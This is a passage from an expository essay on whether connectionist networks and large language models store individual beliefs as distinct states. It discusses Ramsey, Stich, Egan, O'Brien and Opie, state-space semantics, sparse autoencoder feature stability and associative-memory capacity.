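Clark had earlier tried to keep the idea that individual beliefs are causes, in a proposal that Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* describes and replies to. Clark suggested that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. They would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but they would still have called without believing that cats have fur. The test picks out the right cause without anyone having to find a separate state for either belief. If it worked for networks in general, it would refute the premise about networks and leave the one about common sense largely in place.

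Stich uses Clouseau as a counterexample to Clark's test. Suppose Clouseau used his belief about the train to reach his conclusion. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test then wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause. Such cases are common because people often have several adequate reasons for a conclusion or an action.

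Another problem with applying the test to a network is specifying what the network would be like without the item. For the network with two weights, one could subtract 4·k2 from the weights. The answer to k1 stays at 2, so the second item counts as inactive when k1 is the cue. But this subtraction assumes that 4·k2 is the second item's own contribution to the weights. For Network B, one could retrain from the beginning without "Fish have eggs", which would produce something like Network A, or reset only the eight weights from the two special input units. These methods give different networks, and Clark's test has no rule for choosing between them.

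Egan (1995) makes a more general objection in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. She grants something like propositional modularity and accepts that many distributed networks have no discrete part for each proposition, but denies that this shows the representation of a single proposition has no causal role. That would follow only if a representation needed a discrete part to be a cause, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument for this. Researchers who work with distributed representations generally assume that these representations affect what a network does.

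She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anemia. In molecular genetics, the gene is a distinct item with a distinct effect. The complicated chemical structure that realizes it may have no special significance in biochemistry, but nobody concludes that the gene doesn't cause the disease. Similarly, beliefs could be discrete causes in folk psychology even if the structures that realize them look arbitrary to a network theorist. The comparison also answers the argument about common kinds, because a kind in one theory doesn't usually have to be a kind in the theory below it.

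Egan accepts versions of the premises about common sense and networks but denies that elimination follows. Her reply depends on the assumption that network theory describes a level below talk of beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues restricted their argument to networks offered as psychological models, partly to block this kind of reply. But a theory can be psychological and still lie below folk psychology, as theories of vision do when they explain how people see that it is raining. The comparison with genes has a larger gap, because geneticists can trace a gene's separate effect through families and so have evidence that it is discrete without relying on biochemistry. Egan doesn't say what the corresponding evidence would be when Clouseau's two beliefs would lead him to the same conclusion.

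As evidence about common sense, Egan notes that by the age of six or seven, children have the concepts of belief and desire and can use them to explain what people do. She knows of no sign that they have also acquired a view about whether the causes of behavior must be discrete states inside the head, and she finds no such shared view among adults either. Unlike Dennett, she still treats beliefs as inner causes, so on her view the body that Martians control has no beliefs of its own.

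Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a counterexample to the premise about networks. They took the argument to depend on the claim that when the nodes and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They built a network for which they said this was false. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which a modeler can add or delete a single representation. Their reply does not refute the premise about common sense.

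One counterexample would be enough to show that distributed storage doesn't rule out discrete causes, but it would not show that Network A has any, let alone that a brain does. The network in the counterexample must be discrete and distributed in the same respect. If a modeler can switch off one representation because some connections are used only for it, as with "Fish have eggs" in Network B, then the discreteness comes from the connections that aren't shared.

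### From a false theory to no beliefs

Even if common sense is wrong about beliefs in the way the argument describes, beliefs might still exist. Ptolemy had false views about the planets, but Copernicus didn't show that they don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues therefore distinguish theory changes that keep the old entities from those that discard them, as when the theory that heat is molecular motion replaced the caloric theory, which explained heat as a fluid. They know of no general rule for telling the two kinds of change apart, and call it "a judgment call" whether the new entities are different enough from the old ones for the old ones to be discarded.

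Smolensky had compared the relation between connectionist and traditional models to that between quantum and classical mechanics. This comparison supports the view that beliefs exist, since physicists could plausibly say that quantum mechanics gave a better account of the same things classical mechanics described. Ramsey and colleagues noticed this and argued that a better parallel is caloric, a supposed heat fluid that scientists concluded does not exist. Someone who accepts Smolensky's comparison can accept both of the other premises and still hold that people have beliefs, though less discrete ones than anyone supposed.

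The philosopher William Lycan took this approach much further. He was willing to give up large parts of what common sense says about belief and conclude only that we had been wrong about many of belief's properties. The 1990 paper objected that by this standard phlogiston exists too, since we could say it is really oxygen and earlier chemists were badly mistaken about it.

A year later, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich withdrew that objection, having concluded that no correct theory of reference settles whether a term from a badly mistaken theory refers to anything. Theories of reference are meant to capture our intuitions, and most people no longer have clear intuitions when they imagine a theory failing in one claim after another. If folk psychology is as mistaken as eliminativists believe, then "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false. Stich added that even a definite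 answer would be of little interest, because it would depend on whichever way of linking words to things our intuitions happen to favor. He and Warfield later wrote a reply to Clark and Smolensky, which his review cites in doubting that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them.

Stich had thus abandoned the step to elimination while still defending the other two premises against Clark. The premise about networks doesn't need that step, because whether Network A has a separate state for "Dogs have fur" doesn't depend on whether people have beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's evidence that it has no such state was mainly that they could not see one. Ramsey later asked the more basic question of whether the notion of representation helps explain such networks at all.

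## Whether connection weights represent anything in particular

The 1990 argument was about beliefs, and a mind without beliefs could still have contained other kinds of representation. The argument denied that Network A has a separate state for each proposition, but assumed that the weights encode the propositions together. Ramsey later questioned that assumption too. In *Do Connectionist Representations Earn Their Explanatory Keep?* (1997), he argued that nothing in our explanations of networks requires us to treat their weights as representations. *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) extended the criticism to much of neuroscience. Ramsey dates his doubts to the mid-1980s, when he was a graduate student in San Diego. When he asked how a network's units or connections functioned as representations, people often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

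This argument reaches eliminativism in fewer steps. Common sense is committed to inner representations of some kind, so if the true theory of the mind contains none, people have no beliefs. The argument doesn't depend on whether beliefs would have to be functionally discrete, so Egan's doubts about whether common sense requires discrete states don't answer it. Ramsey leaves open whether the brain uses representations. He thinks most of the theories he criticizes could still work once their supporters stop describing them as representational.

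### Rules, weights and the job of a representation

In 1997 Ramsey compared weights with the rules in a classical computer program. A payroll program might contain the rule "pay any hours above 40 at one and a half times the normal rate". The rule is a distinct piece of the program that governs a distinct step, and a programmer can say when it runs and what would happen without it. Ramsey argued that no weight in a trained network encodes a particular command in this way. *How do connectionist networks compute?* (O'Brien and Opie, 2005) quotes a passage in which he accepts that some weights may contribute more than others to some episodes of processing, but holds that the system's know-how is "superimposed on all the weights with no particular mappings". In the two-weight network, for example, the weight 4.24 takes part in both answers, and nobody could read it as the command to answer 2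 to k1.

In his 2007 book, Ramsey asks what job the weights do *as representations*. Philosophers had mostly asked what gives a representation its content, whereas Ramsey asks what makes something function as a representation at all. He calls this the job description challenge. *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's 2011 review of the book, repeats one of its examples. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure in the body is a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it absorbs a chemical. The structure sounds more like a sponge, and calling it a pump would be wrong. Ramsey thinks that many supposed representations in cognitive science are like this. In the opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he complains that people now credit any architecture that produces a performance with encoding the know-how for it, which makes a theory of the mind without representations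 almost inconceivable.

The fifth chapter, *Tacit representation and its problems* (2007), applies the challenge to knowledge that a system is supposed to hold only "inexplicitly", in what it is disposed to do. Together, the two works suggest an argument with four premises:

1. *Job*: a structure is a representation only if its standing for something helps to explain what it does in the system.
2. *Individuation*: all of a network's weights together hold its know-how, so no weight or group of weights stands for one item rather than another.
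3. *Disposition*: if no part of the weights stands for a particular item, then the weights only dispose the network to turn certain inputs into certain outputs.
4. *Redundancy*: we can explain what such a disposition does without saying that it stands for anything.

If all four premises are true, the weights are not representations. Only the individuation premise concerns separate items. Ramsey also expressed it as a puzzle, and *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?* (Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez, 2009) quotes this version from the book. He asks how "truly distinct, specifiable items of content" can be represented simultaneously by exactly the same computational conditions, and doubts that the idea of superposed representations is "even fully intelligible". This seems too strong, because the digits of 324 hold both 2 and 4, and anyone who knows the rule can recover them. The idea makes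 sense, but it's unclear whether it describes a network's weights.

Someone who accepts the individuation premise might still say that the network knows each item tacitly, because it gives the right answer when cued. Ramsey replies that by this standard a copy machine knows how to collate papers, and a vase represents the fact that it will break if hit hard enough. We also couldn't work out which items a network stores from a list of its dispositions, since the two-weight network also responds to cues it wasn't trained on.

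The disposition premise is weaker than it looks, because a whole can represent something even if its parts don't. A town's average income describes its households collectively, although no digit of the figure stands for any one household. A network's weights might similarly represent the general structure of a task. Ramsey's conclusion would then be false, but the individuation premise could still be true, so showing that the weights represent something would not show that they encode each item separately.

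The redundancy premise also needs care, since an engineer could explain the payroll program entirely in terms of voltages. According to Grush's (2008) review of *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey himself accepts that nobody ever strictly needs to mention representations, and asks only that they add something nontrivial to the explanation. *The explanatory need for mental representations in cognitive science* (2003), a reply to the 1997 paper, argues that neither networks nor other models need representations for a *possible* explanation, but that the *true* explanations quite likely do need them. Examining the form of an explanation isn't enough to show this, so we have to look at what the weights of an actual network do.

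### Weights with the shape of a color

O'Brien and Opie examined such weights and began by agreeing with much of Ramsey's complaint. Supporters of neural networks usually treat the activation patterns in the hidden layer as the representations that matter. But these patterns are products of the weights, so their content can't explain how the network produced them. For content to guide that process, the weights themselves must have content.

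They propose that weights represent by *structural resemblance*, meaning that relations among the parts of one thing mirror relations among the parts of another. The two things needn't share any physical property. For example, differences in the length of a thermometer's mercury column match differences in temperature, even though the column isn't itself a temperature.

Ramsey can't easily dismiss this kind of representation, because he accepts a version of it himself. He imagines two driverless cars on a curved track with walls. One has rods on its bumper, and when a wall pushes a rod in, the car turns away. The other has a rudder that runs in a groove with the same shape as the track. Ramsey regards the rods as mere switches, but says the groove stands in for the track and so represents it. If weights resemble something in the network's task and the network succeeds because of that resemblance,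 they seem to count as representations as much as the groove does.

O'Brien and Opie tested the idea on a color-sorting task from Laakso and Cottrell, who had used it to compare networks. The data were 523 reflectance spectra measured from color cards. Each spectrum lists how much light a card reflects at 61 wavelengths, from 400 to 700 nanometers in steps of 5. The network has one input unit for each wavelength, three hidden units, and five output units for red, green, blue, yellow and purple.

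They trained 20 of these networks from different starting weights until each was nearly 100% accurate. Then they compared the 183 weights between the input and hidden layers for all 190 pairs of networks. The correlations were scattered around zero. Networks that did the same job equally well had no simple similarity in their weights, much as Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have predicted. The comparison is crude, though, because it matches the first hidden unit in one network with the first in another. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can therefore look unrelated.

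O'Brien and Opie then looked at the weights one hidden unit at a time. They call the set of weights leading into a hidden unit its *fan-in*. In these networks a fan-in has 61 numbers, one per wavelength, so one can plot it on the same axis as a spectrum. They trained a new series of networks on about 25 spectra each of red, green and blue. In the network they present as typical, one fan-in had roughly the shape of the average red spectrum, another the average green, and the third the average blue.

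This shape matters because of the weighted sum that each hidden unit computes, known as the dot product of its inputs and its fan-in. Suppose there are only three wavelength bands, short, middle and long. A red card reflects 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 of the light in these bands, and a green card 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the fan-in is (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), the same shape as the red card's spectrum, the totals are:

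red: 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.86

green: 0.02 + 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.36

Reversing the order of the weights, to (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), lowers the red card's total to 0.22 and leaves the green card's at 0.36. The fan-in contains the same numbers, but the unit now responds more strongly to green than to red. Among inputs of equal length, a hidden unit always gets the highest total from the one whose shape matches its fan-in exactly. O'Brien and Opie therefore describe a fan-in as a filter for inputs with a certain shape. Because the resemblance between fan-in and input is part of how the network sorts colors, they conclude that it meets Ramsey's challenge.

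The result also bears on the test of common kind. If networks trained on this task regularly develop a hidden unit whose weights have the shape of the average red spectrum, they share a feature that network theory can describe in its own terms. But O'Brien and Opie show the match in only one network and judge it by eye. Measuring it across the whole series, with hidden units correctly paired between networks, would provide much stronger evidence.

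It is less clear whether resemblance can give the weights their *content*. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, raises objections to Ramsey's use of structural similarity that also apply here. If the fan-in resembles the average red spectrum, the spectrum also resembles the fan-in, but the spectrum doesn't represent the fan-in. Resemblance is also very common. The letters in Sprevak's car registration share a structure with the letters in his dog's name, and neither represents the other. A fan-in shaped like a red spectrum might equally match the outline of a hill. O'Brien and Opie could answer that the network receives spectra and not hills, but then the content depends partly on facts outside the weights. Sprevak also points out that a model can be useful because of its structure but get its content from something else, such as its causal history.

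### More items than hidden units

The three-color network is a poor test of superpositional storage because it has three hidden units for three colors. If each fan-in is a filter for one color, the input weights for red are separate from those for green. These weights pass the test of separate location, and by van Gelder's definition they hardly superpose the colors. Ramsey's individuation premise is false of these weights, but he was writing about networks in which every weight helps store many items.

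The 20 five-color networks would have been a better test, since five colors can't each have their own fan-in when there are only three. O'Brien and Opie show no match between fan-ins and average spectra for that task. Contents can outnumber fan-ins by much more than five to three. A layer with 2,048 hidden units has 2,048 fan-ins, so if it has to store 10,000 unrelated facts, most of them can't have their own fan-in.

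When items share a fan-in, the weights can resemble a cue that was never used in training more than they resemble the stored items. In the two-weight network, the single output unit has the fan-in (4.24, −1.41), which serves both k1 and k2. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction, its resemblance is 0.45 to k1, 0.89 to k2, and 0.95 to the cue (1, 0), which the trainer never used. The perfect match is (0.95, −0.32), another unused cue. If weights represent whatever they most resemble, this network represents something it was not trained on. If they represent everything they resemble to some degree, it represents countless other items as well as the stored ones.

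Even in the three-color network, the fan-ins correspond to classes, not to individual cards. An average doesn't determine the values that went into it. At a given wavelength, three cards that reflect 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 of the light have the same average as three that reflect 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A fan-in that exactly matched the average red spectrum would make the network call a particular red card red, but also many red cards it had never seen. Someone with a record of the card's spectrum could subtract its share from the average, but the average doesn't contain that record.

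This hardly matters for sorting colors, because the network only needs to represent what red cards have in common. But the items in the dispute about belief are mostly particular facts, such as where Henry left his keys. A network could represent many classes in its weights, as O'Brien and Opie describe, without separately encoding any member of those classes.

### Dividing the weights by hidden unit

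Ramsey asks how distinct contents can share exactly the same computational conditions. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez reply that he has assumed the vehicle is the whole weight matrix. If each fan-in is a vehicle instead, the matrix divides into rows, one for each hidden unit, and different rows are different computational conditions.

This division isn't arbitrary. Each hidden unit applies its activation function to its own total, so the network processes each row separately. In the two-weight network, by contrast, any pair of perpendicular keys would divide the weights equally well. But the rows correspond to hidden units, and the puzzle was about items. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez use the example of a network Hinton built in 1986, which learned family relationships and could infer some it had not been taught. When it answers that a certain relative of Bob is Mary, many hidden units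 may contribute, and each may contribute to other answers too. If so, Ramsey can repeat his question about each row. Their claim that fan-ins "do not superpose in Ramsey's sense" avoids his problem but doesn't explain how contents that share a fan-in could be distinct.

They also argue, independently, that Ramsey's favored representations fail his own test. If a map is cut up and its squares are put back in the wrong order, a secret agent who has memorized the right order can still find the way with it. They argue that ordinary maps depend on their users too, because what counts as a normal fit between a map and a place depends on a shared practice of reading maps. If they are right, no structure represents something merely by resembling it. The groove beside the track is then in the same position as the rods, but so are O'Brien and Opie's fan-ins. This argument treats networks and classical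 programs alike by denying that either has inner representations, so it doesn't help anyone who hopes to find separate items in the weights.

### Weights and activations in language models

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that the question of what a language model's vehicles are has no single answer, because a model can contain several kinds. We should distinguish contents stored in its weights from contents of the activation vectors that pass through it. Finding a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to Paris doesn't by itself show that its weights hold a separate item for any fact about Paris.

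Mallory also proposes that a relation between two vehicles structurally represents something only if the system has an operation that uses that relation. Attention layers meet this condition because they compute dot products between vectors at different positions in a text. The condition supports part of O'Brien and Opie's account, since a hidden unit's dot product uses the relative sizes of the weights in its fan-in. It gives less support to the idea that similarity between two fan-ins represents anything. The color network never compares one fan-in with another, so a similarity between two of them would not represent a similarity between two colors.

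Many language models are trained only on text, which also makes it hard to say what their weights could resemble. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines what it would take for such a model to represent the world beyond language on an account of this kind.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends the idea of tacit knowledge. The philosopher Martin Davies defined a version of it in 1990 and denied that neural networks could have it. Budding argues that language models can, because features of their architecture satisfy Davies's constraints. The tacit representation that Ramsey criticized was little more than a capacity to produce the right outputs, whereas Davies's version also sets conditions on the causal structure that produces them. A model that met these conditions would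 have more than a disposition to say that Paris is the capital of France, but the structure responsible might still be used for many other facts.

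## Telling contents apart by their place in activation space

Researchers who can't find separate items in a network's weights often find much more order in its activations. O'Brien and Opie found no overall similarity between the weights of their color networks. But in every network, the activation patterns for red cards fell in one region of the hidden layer's activation space, and the patterns for green cards fell in another. This space has one dimension for each hidden unit, so each activation pattern is a point in it. Some philosophers therefore propose telling contents apart by the positions of these points. On this view, a network represents two inputs as having the same content if their points lie close together, and different contents if the points lie far apart.

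### Finding the clusters

The usual method is cluster analysis. Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned to classify speech sounds. A researcher freezes the weights, presents each sound again and records the hidden activations. The middle column of this table gives invented values for this network, and the last column gives values for a second network, discussed later.

| Sound | Network with two hidden units | Network with three hidden units |
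|---|---|---|
| b | (0.90, 0.20) | (0.33, 0.22, 0.63) |
| p | (0.80, 0.10) | (0.28, 0.17, 0.63) |
| a | (0.20, 0.70) | (0.18, 0.27, 0.23) |
| e | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.18, 0.32, 0.13) |

The researcher then computes the distance between every two points. In the first network, b and p differ by 0.1 on each unit, so the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. a and e are 0.22 apart, and each consonant is at least 0.85 from each vowel. The closest pair, b and p, forms the first group, and a and e form the second. These two groups then join at an average distance of 0.96. Drawing these joins produces a tree with two main branches, one for the consonants and one for the vowels.

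The number of clusters depends on where you cut the tree. Cutting it at a distance of 0.5 gives two clusters, but cutting it at 0.2 gives three, because a and e are then separate. The big gap between 0.22 and 0.96 makes two the natural choice here, but a real network may have no such gap.

In 1987, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg did the first analysis of this kind on an artificial network, NETtalk, which had learned to convert written text into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Laakso and Cottrell recount in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) that the resulting tree matched the similarities people hear. Hard "c" was next to "k", and the highest division separated vowels from consonants.

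*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) describes a better test of whether a network can discover categories for itself. The network received simple sentences of two or three words, one word at a time, and had to predict the next word. It also received a copy of its own hidden activations from the previous step, which gave it some memory of the sentence so far. Each word's input code was a row of 0s with a single 1 in a position unique to that word, so all the codes were equally far apart. In the hidden layer, however, nouns separated from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals.

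Word order was the only information about these categories in the inputs, so the network must have learned them, and its weights must be responsible. But the tree for such a network shows only which words are used in similar ways. "Boy" and "girl" are neighbors because they occur in similar sentences, and no branch corresponds to a proposition such as "dogs have fur".

### Comparing positions in different networks

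The philosopher Paul Churchland built a theory of meaning, called state-space semantics, on such findings. In its early form, which Townsend (2023) reviews in *Representation in Neural Networks*, each axis of the space stands for a property, and a point's content depends on its position along each axis. For example, a color might be a point in a space whose three axes measure light in three ranges of wavelength.

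Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that contents can be told apart by their position in activation space only within one network. Two points can have the same position only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties. They wrote that the question of what makes two axes stand for the same property is "just the old semantic identity problem back again". If one network has three hidden units and another has ten, their axes can't be paired one to one. The objection matters for beliefs because two people can both believe that dogs have fur, although no two brains have the same neurons and connections.

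Laakso and Cottrell replied that researchers don't need to match the axes, because they can compare distances instead. In the table, no unit of the second network has the same function as a unit of the first. But each of the six distances between sounds is half as large in the second network as in the first (the distance between b and p, for example, falls to 0.07), so the two networks arrange the four sounds in the same way.

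To measure this kind of agreement, Laakso and Cottrell list the distances between all pairs of inputs in one network, make the same list for the other, and correlate the two lists. For *m* inputs, each list has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 entries. The four sounds give six distances in each network, and the two lists have a correlation of 1. Moving, rotating, reflecting or uniformly stretching either arrangement doesn't change the correlation.

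Laakso and Cottrell tried the measure on networks that sorted 627 color samples into five categories. In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units, but the colors were presented in four different codes. Laakso and Cottrell compare these codes to the senses of different species. Three codes represented the light each sample reflected, as decimals, binary digits or bell-shaped bumps of activity. The fourth numbered the samples from 001 to 627, in an order that grouped them by color. Networks with the same code but different starting weights correlated above 0.87, and networks with different codes for reflected light correlated above 0.8.

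The agreement between codes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the decimal and bell-shaped codes already correlated at nearly 1 before any training. The second experiment, which varied the number of hidden units, is more convincing. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten units, all using the decimal code, correlated at 0.93 on average with one another but at only 0.23 with their own inputs, so they weren't just copying the arrangement of their inputs.

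The same experiment also found a much weaker correlation, only about 0.3, between networks with the decimal code and networks with a version of the numbered code. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right, but learning the same categories still wasn't enough to produce the same geometry.

These experiments partly meet the test of common kind. Ramsey and colleagues argued that networks storing the same proposition need not share any feature that network theory can describe. A pattern of distances between hidden activations is such a feature, and it provides information beyond the networks' behavior, because two networks can give the same outputs while their hidden activations are arranged differently.

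However, the shared feature belongs to the whole set of inputs. One could apply the measure to Networks A and B by comparing the 120 distances among the 16 propositions they were both trained on. If the distances in A matched those in B, "Dogs have fur" would be the proposition that lies at certain relative distances from the other 15. This is a strange account of what two believers have in common, because people can agree about dogs while sharing few other beliefs. Fodor and Lepore's more general complaint was that state-space semantics makes the content of each thought depend on every other thought. Laakso and Cottrell accept that relations to other points determine content, and dispute only the claim that these relations can't be compared.

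### Geometry without content

Two networks can share a geometry without sharing content. A network that classifies two birds and two fish could have exactly the points in the table. Its distances would correlate perfectly with those of the speech network, but it would represent nothing about speech. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such cases by comparing points produced by the same input, so the inputs already supply the link to the world. Churchland's revised theory of 1998 includes this link explicitly, making content depend on both a point's position relative to other contentful points and its causal relations to features of the environment.

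Networks can also do the same task while arranging its contents differently in activation space. Townsend trained many new networks and found that those that sorted colors arranged them consistently, in a way that matched human judgments. But networks that recognized faces could arrange the same people differently. Neuroscientists use a similar method, representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can lead to mistaken conclusions about mechanism.

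Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, gives distances a smaller role. He uses them to identify the vehicles of content, which he takes to be the clusters, but he doesn't count the distances between clusters as part of what the clusters mean, so two networks can represent the same property even if they arrange their clusters differently. He regards a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure as strong evidence that networks trained on the same task share content, but not as a requirement for sharing it.

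This account also answers a later objection from Fodor and Lepore, who argued that adding a hidden unit must add a dimension of meaning, so that a space for "wet and drinkable" would become one for "wet, drinkable and H₂O". Shea replies that the objection assumes each unit has its own meaning. If the vehicles are clusters, two hidden layers of different sizes can sort the same samples into the same clusters.

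Shea's main argument that clusters have content is based on generalization. Trained networks often correctly classify samples they were not trained on, and the activation patterns for these samples tend to fall into existing clusters. This would be a coincidence unless the new samples shared some relevant property with the old ones and the cluster tracked it. Shea therefore takes a cluster to represent the task-relevant property that its training samples share and that distinguishes them from other samples.

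A network can therefore misrepresent a new sample, for example by placing it in the vowel cluster when it isn't a vowel. This partly answers Stich, who asked when, if ever, a network misrepresents a pattern.

But on Shea's account, the content of an active cluster is roughly "this sample has property P". That is a claim about what the network is currently processing, which is very different from a lasting belief that dogs have fur. Shea also argues that his theory avoids eliminativism, because the properties that clusters represent tend to be familiar ones, such as being a vowel. However, the argument of Ramsey and colleagues depends on whether each stored proposition has its own state, not on whether the contents are strange.

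### From a place to a stored item

In reply to a similar proposal, Ramsey and colleagues had already argued that beliefs last much longer than activation patterns. When NETtalk isn't processing any text, its activation space contains no vowel points. The claim that it has a vowel cluster then describes where the points would fall if someone presented the letters again.

A defender of clusters can reply that the weights store an item by being disposed to put it in its cluster. This disposition lasts as long as the weights do. The disposition to put "a" in one place also differs from the disposition to put "b" in another, so the network might seem to have a separate stored state for each.

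Yet several dispositions can have a single basis. The shape of a hill, for example, can send rain that falls at one spot into a lake and rain that falls at another into the sea. Similarly, the two-weight network's answers to k1 and k2 both depend on the same weight vector. The network also responds to every other cue, so if each disposition were a stored item, two weights would store infinitely many items.

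Counting only the dispositions for cues used in training would rely on the network's history, not its weights. It would also fit poorly with Shea's argument, which relies on new samples falling into old clusters. A color network is disposed to put a red card in its red cluster even before anyone shows it the card, so that disposition can't be enough for having stored anything about that particular card.

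For categories, it makes sense to speak of one state with many effects, such as the fan-in for red in O'Brien and Opie's three-color network. It is harder to speak this way about unrelated facts, because no general rule determines all their positions. For each fact to have its own stored state, the weights would need to contain something responsible for that fact's position and not for the positions of the others. Cluster analysis can't show whether they do, because it can't distinguish superpositional storage from storage in separate locations. A lookup table with four rows that gives (0.90, 0.20) for "b", (0.80, 0.10) for "p" and so on would produce the same tree as the first speech network, even though the table stores each item separately.

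### Learned dictionaries of features

Another limitation of trees is that each pattern belongs to only one branch at each level, although it may have several contents at once. Elman points out that "window" is a noun in both "The window broke" and "The boy broke the window", but is the subject only in the first. To study large language models, interpretability researchers now often use sparse autoencoders, which can find several contents in the same pattern.

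A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder has one direction in activation space for each number in the list, and it rebuilds the original vector by multiplying each direction by its number and adding the results. Training favors accurate reconstruction from few nonzero numbers. Researchers call these directions features and the full set a dictionary. Ideally, one feature is active when the text mentions a window, and another when the current word is the subject.

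If the features were the model's own units of content, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, as favorably as possible. A pair counted as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

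For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared only 42% of them. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features had clear interpretations, so each dictionary lacked some interpretable features that another contained. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

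Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, and they note that one general feature in a small dictionary may be replaced by several specific ones in a larger one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that dictionaries of only 15 features matched at an average rate of 93.3% across five runs. So researchers can get stable units by using a few broad categories, but the dispute about belief concerns thousands of specific items. Researchers also choose the number of features themselves.

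In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and larger dictionaries. Many features returned in nearly every run, while a smaller group returned in almost none. These unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did.

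The unstable features weren't simply noise, because together they occupied much the same subspace, a lower-dimensional part of the activation space, in every run. The individual directions within that subspace differed from run to run, much as the weights of the two-weight network don't determine the choice of keys.

All 96 dictionaries describe one model with one set of weights, so their disagreements can't reflect differences in what the model has stored. They might reflect a weakness of the method, since training an autoencoder can end in many different solutions. The stable features could then be real units, and better methods could find more of them. But a plausible interpretation isn't enough to show that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who found that features can look interpretable even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing.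 Stronger evidence requires changing a feature and observing what the model does. Even a stable feature with known effects would be a direction in activation space that many stored facts might help to produce.

### The same arrangement in different language models

Researchers can also compare language models by how their activations are arranged, as Laakso and Cottrell did with color networks. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". He recorded the model's activations at the final period, which is the same token in both sentences, and subtracted one vector from the other. He used many such differences to compute the main direction along which true and false sentences differ, separately for different categories of fact, and then measured how these directions were arranged.

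Across 14 small language models from six families, all 91 pairs agreed to some degree on the arrangement. The average agreement, corrected for how reliably each model's arrangement could be measured, was 0.798. The arrangement was absent at the embedding layer, before any block had processed the text, so it doesn't come from the input codes. It also doesn't seem to come from some models learning from the outputs of others, because two models trained without such a teacher ranked above both families that had one.

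This is better evidence for a common kind than the color networks provide, because the models differ in design as well as size. But it supports only a broad kind, because each direction summarizes many facts of one category. Two models could share the whole arrangement even if only one had stored the fact that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*.

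## How many items shared weights can hold

For simple networks, the theory of associative memory describes superpositional storage exactly, whereas the arrangement of a network's activations doesn't show how its weights store a particular fact. The theory predicts how many items a set of weights can hold and how many errors each retrieval will contain. Being able to count the items also suggests an argument that they are distinct, since it seems odd to deny that a network holds 100 items if it returns the right value for each of 100 keys.

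### Signal and crosstalk

The two-weight network stored a single number under each key. A matrix memory stores a whole vector under each key, with one row of weights for each component of the vector. To store m items, multiply each value v by its key k and add the results:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₘkₘᵀ

The symbol ᵀ indicates that each product is a grid, made by multiplying every component of the value by every component of the key. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace this design to Teuvo Kohonen's work of 1972. Presenting the key of item j gives:

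Wkⱼ = (kⱼ·kⱼ)vⱼ + the sum of (kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ over all the other items i

The first part is the signal, which equals the stored value if the key has length 1. The rest is crosstalk, the sum of the other stored values, each scaled by the overlap between its key and the cue.

Suppose each key has d components, each randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, and each component of a value is randomly 1 or −1. The overlap between two keys is then a sum of d terms, each 1/d or −1/d. Most of these terms cancel, which leaves an overlap with a typical size of 1/√d. Each of the m − 1 other items therefore adds a random amount of about this size to every component of the answer. These amounts are independent, so their variances add, and the crosstalk in each component has a standard deviation of √((m − 1)/d).

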